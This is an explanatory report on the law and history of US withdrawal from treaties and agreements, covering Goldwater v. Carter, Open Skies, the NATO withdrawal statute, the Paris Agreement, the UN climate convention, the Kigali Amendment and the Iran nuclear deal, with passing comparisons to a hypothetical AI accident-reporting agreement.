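Six justices voted to dismiss, but no more than four shared a reason. Powell rejected Rehnquist's reasoning and wrote that the courts could decide a case in which Congress had taken a formal stand. Only Brennan addressed whether Carter had acted lawfully, and his answer would cover few other treaties. The Court also vacated the appeals court's judgment, so the only appellate ruling in the president's favour is no longer a precedent.

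Lower courts have mostly followed Rehnquist anyway. When members of the House sued over George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, Judge John Bates cited Goldwater and held that the case raised a political question, as Wachtel recounts. Presidents have ended dozens of treaties since 1979, usually without constitutional controversy, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors. Judges have never endorsed a president's power to end treaties alone, but if they won't hear a challenge, the president's notice takes effect and the treaty ends for the partner just as if they had.

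### Four treaty exits

| Treaty | President who left | Notice given | Notice period | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defence treaty with Taiwan | Carter | December 1978 | One year | 1 January 1980 |
| ABM Treaty | George W. Bush | 13 December 2001 | Six months | 13 June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Trump | 2 February 2019 | Six months | 2 August 2019 |
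| Open Skies Treaty | Trump | 22 May 2020 | Six months | 22 November 2020 |

The Senate had approved all four treaties by two-thirds votes, and presidents ended American participation in them without another Senate vote. The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, and the INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory.

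On paper, a country could leave the ABM and INF treaties only if it gave notice and decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. In 1979 some senators wanted to require the Senate's approval for leaving the SALT II arms treaty, which had a similar clause. The Justice Department objected that only the president could judge whether such events had occurred. The Senate dropped the proposal and never approved the treaty.

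A president who took office on 20 January 2029 and gave notice that day could withdraw the United States from a treaty with a six-month notice period by 20 July, with three and a half years of the term left.

The waiting period can still help a treaty survive if a new president takes office before it ends, because a government may revoke its notice before it takes effect. Abraham Lincoln's administration revoked its 1864 notice that it would leave an agreement with Britain on warships in the Great Lakes. Trump gave notice on Open Skies early enough that the withdrawal took effect nineteen days after the 2020 election, about two months before Joe Biden's inauguration.

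### Congress tries to slow the Open Skies exit

Congress had tried to lengthen that timetable. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, it required the secretaries of state and defence to notify four committees at least 120 days before the United States gave notice of withdrawal from Open Skies. The secretaries had to state that leaving was in the national security interest and that they had consulted the other treaty members. An earlier House version would have barred the use of defence funds for a withdrawal unless the secretaries certified that certain conditions were met.

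When Trump signed the act in December 2019, he said he would follow the requirement only so far as it was consistent with his exclusive constitutional powers. On 22 May 2020 the two secretaries told Congress that the United States was leaving the treaty, confirmed both required points, and said that Trump had ordered the notice sent at once. The administration formally notified the treaty's members the same day.

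If the administration had started the 120-day delay on 22 May, it could not have given notice until 19 September, and the exit would have taken effect in March 2021. By then, Biden would have been president for two months and could have revoked the notice. However, an administration that intended to obey the law might have started the delay earlier.

Before the announcement, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, had advised that Trump could ignore the waiting period. *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) bases this advice on the president's powers to carry out treaties and to speak for the country abroad. Withdrawal is a message to foreign governments, so in the office's view a law that delays the message takes over part of the president's diplomacy.

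The office's main precedent was *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, a 2015 case about passports. Congress had allowed Americans born in Jerusalem to list "Israel" as their birthplace, although the president's policy was to stay neutral on who governed the city. The Supreme Court struck the law down because only the president can recognise foreign governments. The office reasoned that the country must also speak with one voice when it leaves a treaty.

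It also relied on history. The office knew of no case in which a treaty had stayed in force because Congress wanted it and the president did not. Presidents had sometimes obeyed when Congress told them to *end* a treaty, as Chester Arthur did in 1883, but the office thought they may have done so because they agreed with the policy. Others had refused, as Woodrow Wilson did in 1920 when a shipping law directed him to end treaty provisions.

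The historical argument is weaker than it looks because Congress had apparently never before passed a law to delay or forbid a withdrawal. The lack of any treaty preserved that way therefore shows mainly that nobody had tried. *Zivotofsky* is also a doubtful precedent for treaty withdrawal, because the Constitution gives the Senate an explicit part in making treaties but gives Congress none in recognising governments. The Court also declined in that case to accept a broader claim that the president has exclusive authority over diplomacy.

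The executive branch had long claimed that a president could leave a treaty without permission. The office went further and concluded that Congress could not forbid a president from leaving. The Congressional Research Service found no instance before 2020 of the executive branch making this claim publicly, although the office cited its own memoranda from 1979 and 1988 taking the same position.

Executive branch officials have historically treated the office's opinions as binding, but courts and Congress can disregard them. Some members of Congress protested after the Open Skies exit, but Congress took no formal action. In its 2020 opinion, the office also accepted that Congress can change a treaty's effect inside the United States by statute, and that it can attach reasonable conditions when it offers a president a fast vote on a trade agreement.

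### The NATO withdrawal law

Congress responded more forcefully in 2023, when it passed Section 1250A of the 2024 defence authorisation act. The section prohibits the president from suspending, terminating, denouncing or withdrawing from the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty, unless two thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes a law. It also bars spending on an unapproved withdrawal and requires the president to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days before acting. This appears to be the first American statute to forbid a president to leave a treaty unilaterally. Senators Tim Kaine and Marco Rubio, who is now Trump's secretary of state, introduced the proposal, according to *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law*, an analysis from PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute.

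The law gained practical importance in April 2026, when Trump told Reuters that he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO. Al-Monitor (2026) reported the remark and noted that the executive branch could cite the 2020 opinion to argue that the law is unconstitutional. The Justice Department has not withdrawn that opinion.

If a president gave notice in defiance of the statute, opponents would have a year to get a ruling, because the North Atlantic Treaty lets a member leave only one year after giving notice. Members give notice to the US government, which keeps the treaty's official records, so the United States would in effect notify itself and then inform the allies.

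They would first need someone the courts would allow to sue. A plaintiff must show a concrete, personal injury, and judges have often found that individual members of Congress have none when a president ignores Congress as a whole. The House or the Senate might have a better chance if it voted to sue in its own name. An early version of the NATO law included a procedure for authorising such a suit, but Congress dropped it from the final text. A private plaintiff, such as a company that relied on the simpler export rules for NATO countries, might also be able to sue.

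The political-question argument should be easier to overcome than it was in 1979, because Congress has now taken the kind of formal action that Powell found missing. In its 2012 decision in the Jerusalem passport case, the Supreme Court also held that judges can decide whether a statute unconstitutionally intrudes on the president's power over foreign affairs.

If a court reached the merits, it would probably apply Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 test, under which a president's power is weakest when he acts against a statute. The president would have to prove that the power to leave treaties is his alone. The passport ruling of 2015 appears to have been the first time the Court upheld a president's action on that basis. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Court described further exclusive powers, which may encourage the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service considers the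 result uncertain. The challengers seem to have the better argument under Jackson's test, but they might never find a plaintiff.

A president might also refuse to obey limits on leaving a treaty. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) notes that few scholars had examined what would happen if Congress imposed limits and the president did not comply. Congress could respond by cutting funds, holding up nominations or impeaching the president. Even if a court ruled against withdrawal, judges would be very unlikely to order the commander-in-chief to send troops to defend an ally.

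For an alliance, a president's willingness to defend allies may matter more than formal membership. James Lindsay argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026) that NATO works because members and adversaries believe its members will act, so a president can cripple it by declaring that he won't honour its obligations. A treaty requiring reports on AI accidents would have a similar weakness. Even if Congress forbade the president to leave it, the administration could send reports that contained nothing useful.

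Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced the NATO Shield Act in the House on 24 September 2026 to strengthen the existing NATO law. Under the bill, the president would have to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal, any step towards leaving would lapse after 30 days without congressional approval, and judicial review would be expedited (Raufoglu, 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*). Expedited review would help with the delay in getting to court. The bill would not answer the constitutional objection, because a president who believes that Congress has no say in withdrawal would object to it as well as to the existing law.

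### Are agreements approved by Congress harder to leave?

In *Treaties' End* (2008), Oona Hathaway argues that congressional-executive agreements make firmer promises than treaties do. She notes that in practice presidents withdraw from treaties on their own. But both houses of Congress approve a congressional-executive agreement by statute, and a president can't repeal a statute. She concludes that the president needs authority from Congress to withdraw from such an agreement, which Congress may give in advance.

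Bradley disagrees. In *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements* (2018), he accepts that presidents can't end statutes, but points out that these agreements are also international agreements, which only the president can conclude for the United States. They usually contain the same kind of withdrawal clause that presidents have long used to leave treaties. Congress approves the clause with the rest of the agreement and has rarely reserved the power to use it. If a president can use such a clause to leave a treaty that won 67 votes in the Senate, Bradley sees no good reason why a president can't use one to leave an agreement that won simple majorities in both houses.

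In October 2018, Trump was threatening to leave the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which Congress had approved by statute. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that month that he could lawfully withdraw, according to *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA* (Klehm, 2020). Trump replaced NAFTA with a new agreement instead, so no court had to rule. Ronald Reagan's withdrawal from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, supports Bradley's view, because a statute had authorized the United States to join.

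Hathaway's argument is strongest for an agreement whose approving statute expressly restricts withdrawal. Without such a restriction, a foreign government would be unwise to rely on the difference between a treaty and a legislated agreement. Even with one, it could not be sure that the restriction would bind the president, a question that is also unresolved for NATO's members.

Both sides accept that a president who leaves an international agreement doesn't repeal the law that carries it out. If the United States left NATO tomorrow, American statutes on NATO visas, arms exports and contributions to NATO's budget would appear to remain in force until Congress changed them, although some would have little practical effect. Congress can also pass a new law to replace part of what a president has given up. After Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations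 Act, which provides for the United States to supply Taiwan with the weapons it needs to defend itself. The act contains no promise to fight for Taiwan, but it has stayed in place under every president since.

How much of a law implementing an agreement survives a president's withdrawal depends on how Congress drafted it. Congress wrote parts of the NAFTA statute to stop applying to any country that left the agreement, so withdrawal would have ended their effect without a repeal. If Congress required American AI companies to report serious accidents to a federal agency only while an agreement with China was in force, the duty would end with the agreement. If Congress imposed the duty outright, the companies would still have to report to the agency after a president had stopped passing the information to Beijing.

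### Can a later president rejoin?

A president who wants to rejoin a treaty that a predecessor left could ask the Senate for another two-thirds vote, but would probably not get it. Galbraith's *Rejoining Treaties* (2020) argues that the Senate's original consent normally remains valid after a president withdraws, so a later president can rejoin without a new vote.

Galbraith argues that the Senate's consent to a treaty survives withdrawal. The Senate's resolutions often contain detailed conditions, but typically none that cancels the consent if the country leaves. Presidents sometimes ratify a treaty years after the Senate approved it, so consent doesn't expire when a session of Congress ends. When George W. Bush took the United States back into UNESCO in 2003, he apparently relied on the same statute that had authorised the original entry decades earlier. Galbraith also argues that the president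 may choose whether to use the Senate's consent, but if withdrawal erased it, one person could undo the act of two thirds of the Senate.

She allows for exceptions if the original resolution rules out rejoining, two thirds of the Senate later modifies it, or Congress passes a conflicting statute. She also concedes that her approach would let presidents repeatedly leave and rejoin treaties, as has happened with UNESCO. The United States left again under Trump in 2018 and returned under Biden in 2023, and in 2025 Trump announced another departure for the end of 2026.

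After Trump moved in January 2026 to leave the UN climate convention, Scientific American reported that some legal experts think the Senate's consent to a treaty lapses when the country leaves it. Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) treats both leaving and rejoining as unresolved constitutional questions. Courts may leave both unresolved, which would favour whichever president acted last. Michael Gerrard, a climate law professor at Columbia, told Inside Climate News that if judges call withdrawal a political question, they might say the same about rejoining.

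Shortly before Biden took office, Galbraith applied her argument to the Open Skies Treaty in an article for Lawfare. The Senate had consented to the treaty in 1993, so under her argument Biden had a legal way to rejoin it. His administration decided in May 2021 not to do so, citing Russian violations, and Russia completed its own withdrawal that year.

The Senate's original consent is even less useful for rejoining a treaty between two countries. A multilateral treaty stays in force among its other members and may be open to any country that wants to join, whereas a bilateral one ends when either side leaves. If a president ended an AI treaty with China, a successor might still be able to rely on the Senate's consent, but Beijing would have to agree to the same terms again.

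## Why has US membership of the Paris Agreement changed with each president?

Barack Obama took the United States into the Paris Agreement on climate change, Donald Trump took it out, Joe Biden brought it back and Trump took it out again. None of them asked the Senate to vote. Obama had joined by executive agreement, so past practice allowed a later president to withdraw unilaterally, as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2017) noted before Trump announced any exit.

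Many people conclude that a Senate vote would have kept the United States in the Paris Agreement. Two other environmental agreements allow a rough test of this, because the Senate approved both and Trump's second administration has had to decide what to do about them. They are the 1992 UN climate convention, which is the Paris Agreement's parent treaty, and the Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, which is also backed by a US statute.

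### A text that Obama could accept alone

The Paris Agreement is a treaty under international law, but not all of its provisions create legal duties. Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, sorts the provisions by their verbs and finds that the binding ones mostly concern procedure. Each country must prepare a national plan for limiting its emissions, submit a new and more ambitious plan every five years, and report regularly on its emissions and progress. Each country chooses its own target and does not breach the agreement by missing it.

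Obama's government pledged to cut American emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. The Paris Agreement legally required the United States to report its emissions, but not to meet this target.

The European Union proposed a stronger text that would have required countries to try to carry out their national plans, but not to reach the targets. American negotiators thought this was too close to a duty to achieve the targets, which China and India had also rejected. Under the final wording, countries "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures" with the aim of achieving the objectives of their plans. Bodansky does not think this obliges any single country to carry out its plan, partly because lawyers generally agree that a similar sentence in the 1992 convention, which also used the word "aim", created no legal obligation.

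Republicans controlled the Senate and would not have approved a new climate treaty, so US negotiators accepted only duties in the Paris Agreement that Obama could take on without Congress. Some of these duties were procedural, while others repeated obligations from the 1992 UN climate convention, such as financial help for poorer countries, or matched existing US law.

The plan nearly failed because of one word in the "final draft" that the French hosts released on 12 December 2015. Article 4.4 said that developed countries "shall continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets". Earlier drafts had used different wording, and tired staff had reportedly put in "shall" by mistake. As Lederman (2015) explains in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*, the Americans could not accept "shall" because it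 would have made the targets legally binding, and the US delegation apparently believed that a binding target needed approval from either two thirds of the Senate or both houses of Congress. The State Department had also told the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in October that it was not seeking binding targets.

John Kerry, the secretary of state, recalled thinking "We cannot do this and we will not do this" when he saw the draft. The French reportedly warned that the deal might collapse if the Americans reopened the text, because India and others also wanted late changes. Kerry insisted, and the French accepted that somebody had made a mistake and changed "shall" to "should".

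Some members of Congress still thought Obama needed their consent. In 2015 they introduced four resolutions calling for the agreement to go to the Senate as a treaty, but none advanced (Leggett 2016, *Paris Agreement*). Lawyers also differ on which kind of executive agreement it was. Lawfare classes it as a sole executive agreement, but Obama's administration cited several sources of authority when it reported the agreement to Congress, including the 1992 convention.

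### Two entries and two exits

On 3 September 2016, Obama and Xi Jinping together submitted their countries' acceptances to Ban Ki-moon, the UN secretary-general. The agreement could take effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. A week later, 27 countries producing 39% of emissions had joined. Others soon followed, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November, four days before Trump won the presidential election.

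| Date | Step | President |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2016 | The United States signs | Obama |
| 3 September 2016 | Obama and Xi submit both acceptances | Obama |
| 4 November 2016 | The agreement enters into force | Obama |
| 1 June 2017 | Trump announces that he will withdraw | Trump |
| 4 November 2019 | The United States gives formal notice | Trump |
| 4 November 2020 | The first exit takes effect | Trump |
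| 20 January 2021 | Biden submits a new acceptance | Biden |
| 19 February 2021 | Membership resumes | Biden |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders a second withdrawal | Trump |
| 27 January 2025 | The United States gives formal notice | Trump |
| 27 January 2026 | The second exit takes effect | Trump |

The first exit took almost three and a half years from Trump's announcement, and the second took a year and a week. Both followed the same exit clause, under which a country can give notice only after the agreement has been in force for it for three years, and remains a member for a year after giving notice. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the official notice of the second withdrawal, quotes the clause in full.

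The two periods add up to four years, the length of a presidential term, so the protection they give depends heavily on when a president joins. Obama's acceptance took effect eleven weeks before he left office, so the US could not formally leave until the last eleven weeks of Trump's first term. Biden rejoined on his first day. The three-year period therefore ended in February 2024, while he was still president, and Trump then had to wait only for the one-year notice period. If an AI agreement with the same exit clause took effect in September 2028, the next president could not formally leave before September 2032.

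Trump stopped carrying out the agreement before the United States formally left it. In June 2017 he said that the United States was ceasing "all implementation of the nonbinding Paris accord" as of that day, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, a 2020 note in the American Journal of International Law. The United States remained a member for another 41 months, while its government openly did not pursue the target it had submitted.

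The second notice period ran until January 2026, so the United States was still a member when the annual UN climate conference met in Brazil in late 2025. But it sent no delegation, according to Scientific American.

During the waiting periods, the United States kept its legal status as a party, including its seat, vote and reporting duties, and a new president could easily reverse the decision. The first exit took effect the day after the 2020 election, too early for Biden to revoke the notice, but he only had to submit a new acceptance and wait thirty days to rejoin. The United States was outside the agreement for 107 days.

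China stayed in the Paris Agreement when the United States withdrew. In November 2019, two days after the United States gave notice of its withdrawal, China and France jointly called the agreement irreversible. China's commitment did not depend on American membership, although the two countries' presidents had joined the agreement together. If the United States left a two-country agreement on AI, China would have no remaining partners to keep its commitments to.

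### Domestic climate policy moved separately

Neither joining nor leaving the Paris Agreement changed any American emissions rule. Presidents changed the rules through separate decisions, often years before or after a change in membership.

During Trump's first term, federal agencies loosened energy-efficiency standards and limits on power stations while the US was still in the Paris Agreement. In September 2019, two months before giving formal notice of withdrawal, the administration revoked California's authority to set vehicle standards stricter than the federal ones. States and cities sued over all three changes.

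Meanwhile, many states strengthened their own climate policies. On the day of the 2019 notice, a bipartisan group of 25 governors repeated their support for climate action. They said their states had adopted or strengthened 29 emissions targets since June 2017, and that 19 states had adopted or were pursuing goals of fully carbon-free or clean power. State action had limits, though. The federal government sued California over an emissions-trading arrangement with the Canadian province of Quebec, arguing that the state was running its own foreign policy.

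After rejoining the agreement, Biden pledged a much larger emissions cut of 50–52%, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. His pledge was no more binding than Obama's, and federal agencies still had to write the rules to deliver it. Trump's second administration has undone much of that work. It decided to repeal the endangerment finding, the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health, on which federal climate rules under the Clean Air Act depend. Gelles and Friedman (2026) reported in the New York Times article *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that by November 2026 the United States was no longer trying to reduce its emissions.

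### The climate convention had the Senate's consent

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is an Article II treaty. The Senate consented to it in 1992 by voice vote, without opposition, and George H. W. Bush ratified it. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

For more than thirty years, US membership of the convention looked like good evidence for the value of Senate approval. Trump kept the United States in it throughout his first term, even as he left the Paris Agreement, and his officials participated constructively in its meetings. But in February 2025 he ordered a review of all US treaties and memberships of international organisations, and on 7 January 2026 he directed the government to leave more than sixty of them, including the convention.

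Trump's memorandum defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ceasing to take part or pay, but it was not itself a notice of withdrawal. The formal notice came seven weeks later, on 27 February 2026, and takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The United States is therefore still a party, and Trump could still revoke the notice.

The United States has not been acting like a party to the UN climate convention. Even before the memorandum, the government had failed to submit its mandatory 2025 report on greenhouse gas emissions, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*. This is more serious than missing a Paris target, because the duty to report is binding and the Senate consented to the convention that contains it. In November 2026 the administration did not attend the UN climate conference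 in Turkey. Nineteen members of Congress planned to go instead, according to Al-Monitor's *US lawmakers will go to UN climate talks in Turkey* (2026), but they could not negotiate for the United States.

Nobody appears to have challenged the withdrawal in court so far. Environmental groups said in January that they might sue, and the Center for Biological Diversity called the move unlawful because the Senate had not consented to it, according to Sierra Club's *What’s Next for Global Climate Action After Trump’s Treaty Pullout?*. It would be hard to find a plaintiff with a particular injury, since climate change harms everyone. A state such as California could point to its own flood damage, but it would struggle to show that leaving the convention caused that damage, because the convention contains no specific duty to cut emissions, as E&E News noted. This vague wording had helped the convention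 get through the Senate.

Congress could also try to intervene. Democrats won control of it in the November 2026 midterms, and the new Congress will have about eight weeks before the exit takes effect. But Trump could veto any bill that required approval for the withdrawal, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

The exit will also slow any return to Paris, because only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. A president who applied to rejoin the convention on 20 January 2029 would wait 90 days to become a party again and another 30 to rejoin Paris, returning in late May. Biden's return to Paris took 30 days in all. Opponents might also dispute whether the Senate's 1992 consent still counted.

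### The Kigali Amendment had a statute as well

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, warm the climate far more than the same amount of carbon dioxide. When Obama and Xi joined the Paris Agreement together, they also promised to work for a global agreement to phase HFCs down. Governments reached one the following month in Kigali by amending the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

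Congress passed a law to limit HFCs before the United States joined the Kigali Amendment. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act passed in 2020 with wide support from both parties, and Trump signed it near the end of his first term. Supporters presented it as a source of manufacturing jobs. The act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to phase HFCs down to 15% of their historic level by 2036, according to the National Law Review. It also allows the agency to restrict HFCs in particular products and regulate how companies service and dispose of equipment. The Senate consented to the amendment in 2022.

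Congress has not repealed the statute, and the US does not appear to have publicly given notice of withdrawal from the amendment, so both seem to still be in place. The administration has instead loosened the EPA's rules under the statute.

In May 2026 the EPA revised a 2023 rule that set deadlines for moving new equipment away from HFCs with a strong warming effect. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) describes the old deadlines as burdensome and unrealistic, and gives supermarkets, cold stores and other users more time or easier requirements. The agency cited rising prices to justify the change, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The EPA also plans to reconsider a 2024 rule on leaks and on recovering used gas. Pressure came from industry as well as the White House. Several industry groups had petitioned against the 2023 rule or challenged it in court, as Beveridge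 & Diamond's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* explains.

The EPA used its discretion over particular products, but the statute doesn't let it cancel the overall phase-down by writing a new rule. The relief could therefore be temporary. If supermarkets keep buying HFCs while the permitted supply shrinks, the gas will become scarcer for everyone else. HARDI, an equipment distributors' trade group, predicted in *EPA Publishes Changes to Technology Transitions Rule Including Warning of Future Restrictions* (2026) that the extra demand would probably lead to new restrictions later.

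The statute also required a slower process than the Paris Agreement, which Trump had stopped carrying out in a single speech. The EPA published a proposal in October 2025 and a final rule seven months later, which opponents could then challenge in court. NRDC (2026), an environmental group, did so on 20 July, a week before the rule took effect.

It is hard to tell how much the Senate's consent added, because the statute came first and the 2023 rule, its revision and the lawsuit are all based on it. American companies would still face the phase-down that Congress ordered even without the amendment, and the statute is the EPA's main tool for complying with the amendment.

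### Would Senate approval have saved Paris?

The usual lesson is partly right. Trump left Paris in his first term but stayed in the convention, perhaps partly because the Senate had unanimously consented to it. Bodansky notes that legislative approval generally signals wider domestic support than an executive decision does. He adds that officials may feel more obliged to keep a legal commitment than a political one, and that other governments judge them more harshly for breaking it. If the Senate had approved Paris, it could also have tried to restrict withdrawal.

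The Senate had approved the UN climate convention, unlike the Paris Agreement, but Trump still gave notice of withdrawal without a vote. The notice period was one year, as it was for Paris, and his government had already stopped taking part. This is the best evidence against the lesson that Senate approval makes US membership durable, although approval may have kept the US in the convention for several more years.

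It is hard to credit even those extra years to the Senate's consent. The convention required very little of the United States because its emissions goal was non-binding, at American insistence. Trump therefore had less reason to leave it than the Paris Agreement, which he said imposed draconian economic burdens. Treaties that win two thirds of the Senate tend to be popular or undemanding already, and either quality would help them last even without a Senate vote. The form of consent had stayed the same since 1992, so the change between Trump's two terms also suggests that his administration's attitude to international bodies mattered more.

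The lesson also depends on Obama having had a choice. He could have sent the agreement to the Senate, but he would almost certainly have lost, and the United States would then have stayed out from the start. Something similar happened with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding targets only for developed countries. No president asked the Senate to approve it, and the United States never joined. Joining Paris by executive agreement gave the United States about nine years of membership, in two stretches.

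If 67 senators had supported the Paris Agreement, the United States would probably have stayed in longer. The support of so many Republicans would have made it politically harder for Trump to leave, whether or not the Senate had voted on the agreement. A Senate vote on the same text, with the parties still as divided, would probably have changed little. The targets would still have been non-binding, and Trump could still have announced the US withdrawal in June 2017.

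A law requiring emissions cuts would have been a better safeguard than a treaty vote. Trump's officials would have had to rewrite rules one at a time, defend each in court and leave the main requirement in place, much as they have done with HFCs. But Congress was no more willing to pass such a law than the Senate was to approve the treaty. Both parties and much of the industry backed the AIM Act, which covers HFCs, and without that support it might have fared no better than the rest of American climate policy.

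## Why did the Iran nuclear deal not survive a change of president?

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 had even less legal protection than the Paris Agreement. Barack Obama made it as a political commitment, and the United States carried out its part mostly by declining to enforce sanctions that remained in law. Donald Trump ended American participation on 8 May 2018, less than sixteen months after taking office, without a notice period or a vote in Congress.

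The deal had problems that a more formal text would not have removed. Republicans were almost united against it, its terms were disputed in both parties, and the American side of the bargain consisted of benefits that a president could withdraw alone. Some critics still blame the deal's informality. *Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that Obama contributed to the failure by not seeking a treaty vote or arranging some other approval by Congress in advance.

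### The terms of the exchange

Iran reached the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Its central limits were on uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that splits easily. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons need about 90%. For fifteen years, Iran would enrich to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would check that it complied. In return, the other parties would lift sanctions related to the nuclear programme, though the United States kept its sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights.

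Nobody signed the Iran nuclear deal. When Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, asked why, the State Department replied in November 2015 that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. The department wrote that the deal's success would depend on verification and on Iran knowing that Washington could reimpose sanctions, rather than on signatures or legal force (quoted in Weybrecht, 2015, *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*).

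Obama could carry out the American side of the deal alone because Congress had let the president waive most of the sanctions it had passed. As Weybrecht pointed out at the time, the law never changed, so a later president could use the same discretion to bring the sanctions back. The waivers also expired unless the president renewed them. The one covering foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil lasted 120 days at a time, so the deal would fail if a president stopped signing renewals.

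The negotiators did plan to make the deal more durable later. The United States promised to ask Congress to end the sanctions eight years after the deal's formal adoption, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Adoption came in October 2015, so the United States could have waited until October 2023, after two presidential elections, to ask Congress.

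On 20 July 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Parts of the resolution were legally binding, but it didn't make the deal itself binding or require the United States to lift its own sanctions. The resolution ended earlier UN sanctions and set up a procedure for restoring them, known as *snapback*. Any participant could complain that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments, and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning if another permanent member wanted them back.

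### Congress reviews the deal

On 9 March 2015, before the deal was reached, 47 Republican senators published an open letter, organised by Tom Cotton of Arkansas, warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an agreement Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen". All but seven Senate Republicans signed and no Democrat did, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP senators warn Iran on potential nuclear deal*. Obama accused the signatories of making "common cause with the hardliners in Iran", according to the Belfer Center's *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders*.

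Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that such a revocation would violate international law. The Opinio Juris blog post *47 US Senators Send Iran's Leader an Unnecessary(?) Primer* (2015) found no legal errors in the senators' account of American law. Zarif and the senators could both have been right about a binding executive agreement, but the final text was only a political commitment, which greatly weakened his objection.

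Congress then gave itself a formal role by passing the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. The act covers any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme that commits the United States to do something, whether or not it is legally binding, so Obama could not avoid review by keeping the deal informal. He had to submit the deal within five days of reaching it and could not lift statutory sanctions while Congress reviewed it. Congress had sixty days to review a deal submitted that summer and would have thirty for any later one.

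To block the sanctions relief, Congress had to pass a resolution of disapproval, which Obama was certain to veto, and then override the veto with two thirds of both houses. The deal could therefore survive with the support of only 34 senators, whereas a treaty needs two thirds of the senators voting.

On 10 September 2015, a Senate motion to end debate on the disapproval resolution failed, with 58 votes to 42 when it needed 60. All 54 Republicans and four Democrats supported it. Two more attempts failed the following week, so the resolution never reached a final vote. The House rejected a resolution to *approve* the deal by 269 to 162, with no Republican in favour. When the review period ended on 17 September, Obama was free to issue the waivers, although majorities in both houses had voted against the deal.

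The act also made it easier for opponents to restore the sanctions later. Every ninety days the president had to decide whether he could certify that Iran was complying and that the sanctions relief was proportionate and vital to national security. If he did not certify, Congress could fast-track a bill restoring the sanctions, but it had created no such procedure for making the relief permanent.

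### How Trump left

Trump certified the deal twice in 2017, then refused in October on the formal ground that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. His refusal gave Congress sixty days to use a fast-track procedure to restore the sanctions. Republicans controlled both houses, but Congress did not restore them, so the decision went back to the president.

In January 2018 Trump renewed the sanctions waivers but said he would not do so again unless European governments agreed to fix the deal. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

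On 8 May, four days before the oil-payments waiver was due to run out, Trump announced that the United States was leaving. The State Department notified Congress the same day that it was revoking waivers. These had suspended parts of four statutes, which covered foreign banks, investment in Iranian energy, shipping and insurance, among other business. Trump's order gave officials up to 180 days to restore everything, and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026) describes how they did it:

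- On 27 June, the Treasury began ending permission to import Iranian carpets and food and to carry out contracts with Iran's passenger airlines.
- On 6 August, Trump signed an order restoring sanctions on Iran's purchases of dollar banknotes and precious metals, its car industry, and support for its oil trade and central bank. Some took effect later.
- On 5 November, the remaining sanctions returned, and the Treasury listed more than 700 people, companies, aircraft and ships.

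The delay gave companies time to end their business in Iran, but Iran had no chance to contest the exit during it. The French oil company Total signed a large gas contract in July 2017 and had left the project by August 2018.

Inspectors had not found a breach that would explain the decision. In 2016, Iran twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and corrected the excess both times. On 9 May 2018, the day after Trump's announcement, IAEA director general Yukiya Amano said that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments.

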